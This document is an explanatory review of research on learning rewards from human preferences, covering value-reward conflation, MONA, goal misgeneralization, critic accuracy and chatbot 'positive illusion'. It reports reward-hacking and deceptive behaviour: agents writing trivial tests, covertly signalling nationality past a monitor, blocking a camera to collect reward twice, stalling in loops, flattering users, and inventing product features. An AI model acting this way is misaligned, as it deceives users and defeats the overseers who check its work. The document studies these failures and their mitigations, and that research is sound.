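Reward models usually learn from people's comparisons between clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people choose between two clips by the sum of the rewards within each, known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this describes people's choices poorly. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second contains any damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

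Their alternative is that people judge by regret, meaning how much a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is:

regret = V\*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V\*(end))

Here V\* is value under the best policy. The dog's step back has a regret of 9 − (−1 + 8) = 2, which is its advantage with the sign reversed, and the step forward has a regret of 0. Both steps have a partial return of −1, so the standard model predicts that people will choose between them at random. The regret model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the regret difference of 2 and predicts that 88% will prefer the step forward.

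To compare the two models on a task with known rewards, Knox and colleagues taught people to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. The rewards were in dollars: +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and small costs for driving. Participants then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They scored each model by its prediction error on choices it had not been fitted to. The error was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

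Neither model predicted individual choices very well, but the regret model improved on guessing by 0.12 and the partial return model by only 0.07. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, which is more direct evidence that they look beyond the clip.

The choice of model also affected what an agent learned. When Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into small training sets, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With large training sets both models did well, although the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those comparisons, that model produced policies worse than driving at random.

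Partial return has a further weakness when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action gives 0 and a gamble gives either −10 or a prize, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. Someone who compares outcomes by their rewards, and never makes a mistake, gives the same answers in both cases, because either prize beats 0 and 0 beats −10. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, whatever the outcome.

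These participants had just learned what everything in the task was worth, and they could see the whole map. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. That assumption is less likely to hold for a long piece of software or a medical plan, where people may compare what the agent did with a mistaken idea of the best alternative.

### How reward learning recovers value

Marklund and colleagues work out what happens when people judge by where things lead and the software assumes that they judge by reward alone. In their model, a person's liking for a clip depends on its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards along the way plus the value of the final state:

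r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s₋₁ before the end) + V\*(final state)

This model is almost the same as the regret model. If two clips start in the same state and outcomes are certain, the starting value cancels and both models predict the same choices.

Now take the shortest possible clips, in which an agent leaves state s₀ and arrives in either s₁ or s₁′. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the function in the Bradley-Terry formula. The person prefers the first clip with probability:

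σ(r(s₀) + V\*(s₁) − r(s₀) − V\*(s₁′)) = σ(V\*(s₁) − V\*(s₁′))

The reward at s₀ is common to both clips and drops out, leaving only a difference in value. The software fits a learned reward, r̂, on the assumption that the person was adding up rewards. For the same pair of clips it predicts:

σ(r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₀) − r̂(s₁′)) = σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′))

With unlimited data, training makes the two probabilities equal. Different inputs to σ always give different outputs, so the differences inside the brackets must also be equal: r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) = V\*(s₁) − V\*(s₁′). If the comparisons link all the states, this equality holds for every pair, so the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

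The only error in this derivation is that the software labels the learned numbers as rewards when they are values. The person judges correctly where each state leads, and the learned numbers predict the person's choices perfectly.

Longer clips contain more rewards along the way, so the result is a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues define conflation to cover such mixtures. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

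(1 − β) × r + β × V\*

for some β above 0 and up to 1. They call β the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the agent's reward is pure value. They acknowledge that learned rewards in practice are unlikely to fit this formula exactly, though they expect anticipated rewards to influence them heavily.

### A correct estimate that traps the agent

One might expect conflation to be harmless or even helpful, since it rewards an agent for making progress. Marklund and colleagues constructed a small example in which it leads to the worst possible behaviour. There are three states:

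- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a probability of only 0.01 per step, and then arrives in the intermediate state.
- The intermediate state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal has a reward of 20. From there the agent always returns to the common state.

The aim is to maximize average reward per step, and the best policy is to always move on. A full trip then takes an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. The rewards total 0 − 1 + 20 = 19 over 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

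In a task that never ends, total reward grows without limit, so value here means how much more reward an agent earns by starting in one state instead of another, after subtracting the average of 0.19 for each step. If the common state has a value of 0, the goal's value is 20 − 0.19, or about 19.8, because the goal gives a reward of 20 and takes one step to return to the common state. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1 and leads to the goal in one step, so its value is 19.8 − 1 − 0.19, or about 18.6.

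These values are reasonable. The intermediate state is unpleasant, but reaching it means the long wait is over and the goal is one move away. A person who understood the task would be pleased to see the agent there.

Now give an agent exactly these values as its reward:

| Policy | Average of the values used as reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | (18.6 + 19.8) / 102 ≈ 0.38 | 0.19 |
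| Reach the intermediate state and stay | 18.6 | −1 |

The agent stays in the intermediate state forever. It collects 18.6 per step by its own count but −1 by the person's, and no policy can do worse by the person's count. The estimate of 18.6 was correct, but it was wrongly used as a reward for each step. The state is worth 18.6 only to an agent that goes on to the goal, which this agent never does.

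With the same numbers, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.06, so a reward made up of 93% true reward and 7% value is enough to produce the worst policy. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the agent gets stuck if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

Treating value as reward causes problems in environments where the agent can't visit the rewarding state often and can remain in a state that is valuable only as a step towards it. In environments with neither feature, it may do little harm.

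### Stuck on the ladder

Something similar happened to a real agent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agents in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* learned from examples of human play and from comparisons between clips. As Marklund and colleagues recount, the learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, which is a good place for a player who is about to continue toward the key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game, and the agent would have stopped receiving learned reward.

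Agents can also stall near their goal for a different reason. In another game, Private Eye, an agent moved left and right under the window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues think its reward model had learned to reward nearly catching the suspect, which they regard as a separate problem.

Their hypothetical example of an AI therapist has higher stakes. Therapists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder ask patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward model trained on experts' choices between therapy transcripts would probably give credit for the early one-minute exercises, because they are a good sign. But a cured patient leaves, and the AI can then earn no more reward from them. An AI that maximised the learned reward might therefore repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.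 Its developer would presumably notice and patch this, but the next version might get stuck on a different intermediate step.

### Shaping and advantage as reward

Engineers knew about this problem long before they learned rewards from people. They often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent that gets feedback only at the end learns slowly. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. It earned reward for getting closer, so it rode in circles, because part of every circle brought it closer.

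Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a solution the following year. The designer picks a function Φ, called the potential, that estimates how promising each state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, the designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the true reward. The agent gains when its prospects improve and loses the same amount when they get worse, so it can't collect extra reward by going in circles. This potential-based shaping speeds up learning without changing which policies are best.

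In the three-state example, we can use the values themselves as the potential, with no discounting:

| Move | True reward | Added by shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to intermediate | 0 | +18.6 | 18.6 |
| Intermediate to goal | −1 | +1.2 | 0.2 |
| Goal to common | 20 | −19.8 | 0.2 |
| Staying in the intermediate state | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The full trip still earns 19, and staying in the intermediate state still earns −1 per step. The same numbers no longer trap the agent, because it receives the change in value rather than the value itself. However, the designer must know the true reward to add shaping to it. Shaping therefore helps designers give hints about a goal they can already specify, but it doesn't separate reward from value in human judgments that mix the two.

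Advantage avoids this problem if people's judgments do express it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that an agent trained on exact advantages under the best policy has the same optimal policies as one trained on the true reward. In every state, the best actions score 0 and all others score less, so the highest possible total is 0, and the agent can reach it only by always taking a best action. In the three-state example, staying in the intermediate state has an advantage of about −1.2, and moving on has an advantage of 0. These are the shaping table's totals for the same two moves, minus the average reward of about 0.19 per step. Subtracting the same amount from every step doesn't change which policy has the highest average, so moving on is optimal under both rewards.

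Learned advantages aren't exact, however. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't change if every score rises by the same amount, so they can't determine where zero is. Suppose the learned scores are all 0.1 too high. Correct actions then earn 0.1 each instead of zero, and an agent that adds up its scores will avoid finishing a task if it can find a loop of correct-looking actions. If the scores are all too low, every step lowers its total, and the agent will try to end the task as quickly as possible, perhaps by failing. In experiments by Ho and colleagues, some dog trainers made the same kind of error as scoring too high when they gave treats for moves that deserved a zero.

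Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, with simulated preferences based on regret. They compared an agent that added up the learned scores over time with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better agent was the one they had predicted, based on whether any loop had a positive total score and whether the best policy ends the task.

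They describe mistaking advantage for reward as "not particularly harmful" if developers deal with where zero is set. One partial fix is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, where every step is worth 0. They still warn that in practice this error often gives agents an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing. Marklund and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that agents trained on approximate advantages do badly. The results are consistent with a milder conclusion, since most runs showed no difference. However, it is hard to judge from grid worlds with simulated preferences how often the problem would arise in larger systems.

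The safer of the two agents takes whichever available action has the highest score, so adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change its choice. Knox and colleagues point out that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT have in effect been using this approach. They treat each reply as a complete task and train the model to get a high score for it, without counting scores from later in the conversation. This is hard to justify if human preferences express reward, because it ignores the future, but it is correct if they express advantage, which already takes the future into account. The approach also happens to protect against a constant error in the scores. Developers would lose that protection if they went on to train agents to maximise the sum of such scores over a long task.

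### Separating goals from beliefs

Another approach is to change the model of human choice so that the software infers the rewards that would explain judgments about value or regret. Marklund and Van Roy introduced one such model, the bootstrapped-return model, in a 2024 paper on separating people's goals from their beliefs. Under this model, a choice that seems to show a liking for vegetables could count as evidence of a belief that vegetables are healthy.

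Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose according to regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Their algorithm starts with a proposed reward function, estimates the values that would follow from it, predicts the preferences those values would produce, and adjusts the rewards to fit the data. Estimating the values is the difficult part, because the best policy changes whenever the proposed rewards do. To avoid solving the task again each time, they prepared a set of policies in advance and used whichever scored best. That was practical on a grid, but they describe the equivalent for language models as an open research problem.

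The method also assumes that people know where each state leads. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables because she wrongly thinks they will cure her insomnia. Software that assumes her beliefs are accurate might conclude instead that she likes the taste. Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate means from ends perfectly, and in their example a 7% mixture of the two is already too much.

### Approving one step at a time

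Instead of removing foresight from human judgments, a developer can leave it there and stop the agent from adding any of its own. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Under MONA, training considers only the score for the current action and ignores all later ones:

score = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's judgment of each step rather than by discovering which plans succeed. This implements an idea close to Christiano's approval-directed agents.

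MONA would keep the agent from getting stuck in the intermediate state of the three-state example. Staying there leads to a state worth 18.6, while moving on leads to one worth 19.8. If the agent is scored on the state its action leads to and considers only the next score, it moves on. The original agent got stuck because it could collect 18.6 repeatedly, but a myopic agent gives no weight to later scores.

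Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but did poorly on separate, thorough tests, where the MONA agent did better despite a lower measured reward.

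In another setting, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers altered the nationality.

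In the last setting, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's approval, the MONA agent needed to look further ahead to perform well. Even with large errors, they found a planning distance that gave good performance without the cheating.

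The approval has to be a prediction, because a score based on what actually happens gives the agent a reason to influence what happens, including in ways the overseer would reject. In one variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of the rewritten application with the result of passing it to a fixed copy of the decision-maker. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to that copy, and the cheating returned.

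MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns the stored answers, and a chatbot could still flatter its user within a single reply. The agent also has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA removes only the incentive that training provides. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher, argued in 2020 that a model might learn to plan ahead even if its training rewarded only the current step.

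MONA also limits performance, because the agent learns only strategies that the overseer can recognise as promising. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it, because no overseer would have approved it. In Go, where the reward is winning, missing such a move would have no benefit. When the reward may be wrong, a strategy that no expert understands could be brilliant or could exploit the error, and people may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers of current systems to improve their monitoring first, and to keep MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

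## What the value estimates inside trained agents predict

A critic predicts how much training reward the current policy will collect, so its estimates can match what a person would endorse only as far as the reward does. The estimates are also reliable only in situations like those covered in training. The effect of poor coverage is easiest to see in a video game where nobody disputes the reward.

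### The coin and the wall

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

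A critic could not have learned from the training levels that the coin mattered and the wall didn't. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the coin is 20 steps away, the state is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2. A critic can predict this value correctly from the distance to either the coin or the wall.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic was therefore wrong even about training reward, since its estimate should be low when the agent is at the wall and the coin is somewhere else, because the agent is about to collect little or nothing.

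When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although in a typical episode the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An agent heading for the place its critic valued most would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent had apparently learned to move right rather than to seek the wall, which its critic had learned to value highly.

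In PPO, the critic's value estimates help determine which actions training reinforces, but the policy network alone chooses the actions. No training level had anything beyond the wall, so the agent never learned to stop there. Langosco and colleagues think the two networks also differ in what they learn easily.

Inspecting the critic therefore doesn't tell you what the agent pursues. Someone who inspected this critic would have predicted that the agent would stand next to walls. Langosco and colleagues add that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values. Value estimates are more closely tied to behavior in systems that consult them when they act, such as AlphaGo, which used them to search for moves.

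In another of their games, an agent treated a means as an end even though its reward was correct. It needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

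### Training on levels that separate the goals

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more randomisation helped further.

However, the share of training levels that must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one varies between tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small grid worlds in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. In two of them, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough.

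Ordinary training maximises the average return, which rare levels barely affect. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which shows only that the failure is possible.

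One alternative is to train the agent to minimise its worst-case regret, where regret is how far its return falls short of the best achievable. An adversary looks for the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse ignores the cheese and heads for the corner, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese away from the corner, and the average loss could rise from 0.01 to 1. A policy whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible provably stays within that margin of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

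In practice, the adversary has to find those levels and estimate the regret. When the researchers supplied the exact best return for each level, their strongest method avoided the wrong goal in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. With estimated regret, the same method did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests task. High returns are hard to reach by luck in that task, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

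All this assumes that the reward is right in the rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. If those levels are exactly where the reward departs from what people would endorse, training on more of them teaches the agent the reward's error.

### Critics in language-model training

When a language model earns reward only for a correct final answer to a math problem, the value of a half-written solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Researchers can measure this probability by letting the model continue from the same point many times and counting how often it succeeds.

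In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured the probability of reaching a correct solution from each step by sampling 256 continuations, then compared it with their critics' predictions. The critics looked well trained by the usual measure, since their predictions accounted for 70% to 90% of the variance in returns. But the critic of the largest model came within 0.05 of the measured probability at most 65% of the time. Given five possible next steps, it picked the best one at close to the chance rate for most of training. Its errors also grew at later steps in a solution, perhaps because openings resemble the training data and later steps are more varied.

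Newer critics have much the same weakness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *TPPO* whether a critic's estimate moves in the right direction when the chance of success changes. The estimate did so 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one solution, the model correctly derived sin²x = 0 and then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only answer. The measured chance of success fell by 0.99, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.04.

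In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues counted only changes in the chance of success that stood out from the noise, and ordinary critics still scored about 51%. This addresses the possible objection that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so the measured direction is often noise.

Part of the explanation lies in how critics learn. Every position in a solution has the same training target, namely the final result R. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, show that the critic's average squared error over a solution splits into two parts:

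average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of the vₜ

Here vₜ is the estimate at position t and v̄ is the average estimate. The variance term penalises a critic for changing its estimate during a solution. Suppose a solution succeeds, and the true chances of success at four points were 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. A critic that outputs exactly these values has an error of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, while one that outputs 0.6 throughout has an error of 0.16.

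This would not matter with unlimited data, because the true probability minimises the average squared error across successes and failures. But a critic rarely gets many attempts from the same half-written solution. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring positions, which share nearly all their text, push the critic in nearly the same direction. The critic therefore separates good solutions from bad ones but misses sharp changes within a solution. Training it at only three well-spaced positions per solution reduced its error by 11% to 36%, depending on how far along the solution was.

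Wang and colleagues instead changed the critic's structure so that each token adds to or subtracts from a running total. Directional accuracy rose only to 52.7%, yet models trained with this critic scored 7 to 8 points higher on reasoning tests than models trained with ordinary PPO. Apparently a critic can help training even when most of its individual judgments are barely better than guesses, so a trained model's success is weak evidence that its critic's estimates are accurate.

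Developers still use critics at large scale. *T1* (2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter agent for computer-terminal tasks with a critic of the same size. It tracks the critic's quality by the share of variance explained, the same measure that looked good in the VinePPO experiments. Even when the reward is exactly what people want, the estimates of a critic with these weaknesses are weak evidence of whether people would endorse a particular step.

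### Value neurons

A language model may contain information about its chances of success even if it has no critic. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports recovering such information from models' internal states across different subjects and model sizes. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) investigated where in the model this information is located.

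Researchers trained a probe, a small network that reads the activations in one layer and predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. The probe learned by temporal-difference learning, as critics do. They then removed its inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights, and found that it predicted about as well from fewer than 1% of the layer's neurons. They call these "value neurons", by analogy with brain cells that represent how valuable something is.

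To see whether the model depends on these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in a single layer. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. The damage was mostly limited to reasoning, as the results for one layer show:

| Test | Type | Normal accuracy | Value neurons set to zero |
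|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A probe trained on different samples might select different neurons, and some of the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activations. Zeroing such neurons could damage the model's reasoning even if they have nothing to do with value.

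The probe's predictions are only modestly accurate. Given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, the probe scores the first higher about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. It does this before the model has written anything. Using only the length of the question gives 62%, and for one of the four models it is more accurate than the probe on both tests. The neurons may therefore partly encode how hard a question looks.

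When comparing the probe with human judgment, its training target matters more than its accuracy. Xu and colleagues trained it to predict whether an answer would be marked correct, not whether a person would approve of it. If a model wrote a program that passed its tests by storing the expected outputs, a probe trained on test results should give the program a high score, but the programmer who asked for it would not. Finding neurons that track approval would require a probe trained on people's judgments, which might pick out different neurons.

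### The preferences that language models state

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer and look for a pattern. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had them choose the state of the world they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and then fitted a utility to every outcome. Their formula resembles Bradley-Terry but lets some utilities be less certain than others:

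P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average is 1 for x and 0 for the other outcome, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it should choose x 69% of the time.

The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities described its choices. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of triples, compared with a quarter for random answers. Simple probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal states. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

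Stated preferences, like human judgments, mix means and ends. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations can each lead to a good or a bad ending, with different probabilities. Larger models came closer to rating the starting situations as a value function would, by where each is likely to lead.

The models have some preferences that few people would endorse. To compare human lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where U is the utility of N lives, and looked for the numbers of lives with equal utility. If a = 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life in the first counts as much as ten in the second. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues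 note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

How far we can rely on these numbers depends on how stable the preferences are. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from the same list, making 100 ladders of seven steps each. For example, a ladder about religious freedom might run from a law that permits worship only at home to one that protects it everywhere. If a model prefers the middle version to some unrelated outcome, it should also prefer every stronger version to that outcome.

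Models put two steps in the correct order 97% of the time when they compared them directly. But when they compared each step with the same unrelated outcome, they chose every higher step at least as often as the one below it in only 59.5% of cases. This figure ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across models. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues reported. Reasoning before answering raised the figure for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest.

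The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A smooth rising curve still fitted the choices well on average, so the models did respond to the strength of an outcome. The test is also lenient, because a model that ignores the changes entirely has a flat curve and passes. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, had notably flat curves. The two sets of results are probably compatible, because three outcomes drawn at random from 500 tend to be far apart in utility, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. The utilities seem precise enough for broad comparisons, but calculating an exchange rate between lives requires more precise ones.

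Forced choices can hide indifference and indecision in models, as they do in people, so *Mind the Gap* (2026) also lets models reply that the options are equal or that it depends. A preference expressed in a questionnaire may not affect anything else the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites work by Slama and colleagues in which measured preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

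### Learning the evaluator's mistakes

In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the training levels were too narrow. Rewards based on human feedback contain errors, and Skade argues in the online post *What Values May an AI Learn?* that a critic will tend to learn those errors.

The argument uses an imaginary chatbot with three parts. An actor proposes a reply, a model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic reads the model's internal activity and scores the proposal. The chatbot sends replies that score highly. A person then rewards replies that seem helpful, harmless and honest, and the critic learns to predict that reward.

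Suppose the critic learns to assign lower value to replies that contradict what the model represents as true. That would be a kind of honesty, and it predicts reward fairly well because people punish falsehoods they notice. But to predict the user's response, the model must also represent what the user believes, so the critic could just as easily learn to assign lower value to replies that contradict those beliefs. The two rules are about equally simple, and they give different estimates only when the user is mistaken. In those cases the user rewards the reply that agrees with the mistake, so training favours the rule based on the user's beliefs.

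Suppose the user is wrong about 5 topics in 100 and rewards whatever sounds true to them. A critic that scores honesty predicts the reward correctly on 95 topics, and one that scores agreement with the user predicts it correctly on all 100. Skade generalises this to other good qualities. Whatever people are trying to reward, they make some predictable mistakes, and a critic that also predicts those mistakes will have a lower error.

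The mistakes do have to be predictable. If the user pressed the wrong button at random 5 times in 100, neither rule would predict the mistakes, and honesty would be at no disadvantage. There is some evidence that real mistakes follow patterns. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that annotators' harmfulness ratings differ between paired requests that ask for the same thing in different words. Phrases such as "ignoring alarms" may sound worse than a technical equivalent, and a critic could learn to react to them.

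The cases where the rules disagree also have to be common enough to affect training. The grid-world results suggest that a critic might keep either rule if the two rarely disagreed. Adding more of these cases stopped the mouse from running to the corner, but it would make this problem worse, because here the feedback in them is wrong. Better feedback would help, for instance from people who use AI tools to check claims before rating them. Skade expects this to reduce the errors but not remove them, since a more capable AI could also predict its evaluators in more detail.

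Real critics may not be good enough to learn the rule that predicts best. Those used in mathematics training miss most changes within a solution, and modelling a rater's false beliefs seems harder than detecting a wrong step. But they are better at distinguishing whole answers, and a flattering answer may differ from a blunt one throughout. The argument is therefore more convincing for broad habits such as flattery than for detailed models of each evaluator's errors.

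It also relies on the critic controlling what the chatbot says, which it does in Skade's design because the chatbot sends only replies that the critic scores highly. In CoinRun, the policy acted without using the critic and pursued something different. Skade says that current language models are not built like the imaginary chatbot. They have no separate actor, model and critic, and they start from human writing, which probably explains much of why they are "mostly nice". Skade worries that further reinforcement learning may weaken the influence of human writing, or that later systems may lack it.

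A commenter on the post raises a related difficulty. AI systems may well come to share many human concepts, because the part of the system that models the world needs them. But a critic has to model the reward signal, so it is less likely to settle on a concept like honesty, even if the rest of the system represents it. Another commenter replies that rewards can carry more information than this implies, especially as developers increasingly use language models to judge answers against written criteria, which can include ethical ones. A critic trained that way could learn the judging model's mistakes instead of a human rater's.

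## Approval in the moment and judgment in hindsight

People often change their minds about advice once they learn how it turned out, even though they still want the same things. A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution is pleased when a chatbot recommends a cheap one, and annoyed when the television arrives with a 4K screen. Most of the feedback that trains AI assistants is given before people learn how the advice turned out. These early ratings depend partly on what people expect to happen, and much of that expectation comes from the chatbot they are rating.

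### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate what a user wants from what the user predicts. They consider someone who talks to an assistant and then acts on what they heard. The user's utility, U, is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow from those actions. The user's preferences determine the rewards and stay fixed throughout. When the conversation ends, U still lies in the future, so it has to be estimated:

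- Foresight value is the utility to expect if the world is as the user now believes it to be.
- Hindsight value is the utility to expect according to a separate model of the world, which has not seen the conversation.

The assistant's words affect both foresight value and hindsight value, because they influence what the user does next. Foresight value, unlike hindsight value, also depends on how the user expects those actions to turn out.

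Suppose a shop sells a single television, which has a 4K screen. Buying a set with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, buying one without it is worth −1, and leaving empty-handed is worth 0. If the chatbot gives the true resolution, the customer leaves and both values are 0. If it says the set has 8K, and the customer is 90% sure that this is true, the customer buys it:

foresight value = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

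hindsight value = −1

Training on foresight ratings reinforces the false reply, and training on hindsight ratings discourages it.

An assistant can raise foresight value by finding the customer a better product or by making a product sound better, and the second method works even when the shop has nothing suitable. Liang and colleagues use the term "positive illusion" for an assistant exaggerating or inventing good features and playing down bad ones. This behaviour can arise without any developer intending it, because it earns higher ratings.

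Judgments in hindsight also have to come late enough. If people judge after N further steps, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum error is 9 for immediate feedback (N = 0), about 1.1 after 20 steps, and about 0.05 after 50.

### Chatbots that recommend things

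Liang and colleagues tested these ideas in an online shop, a restaurant guide and an advice service for online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In each conversation the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see a table of the features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask about the features. The customer had an absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wanted the lowest price.

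The researchers measured true utility as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing.
- −1 if the customer buys something that lacks the required feature.
- Otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

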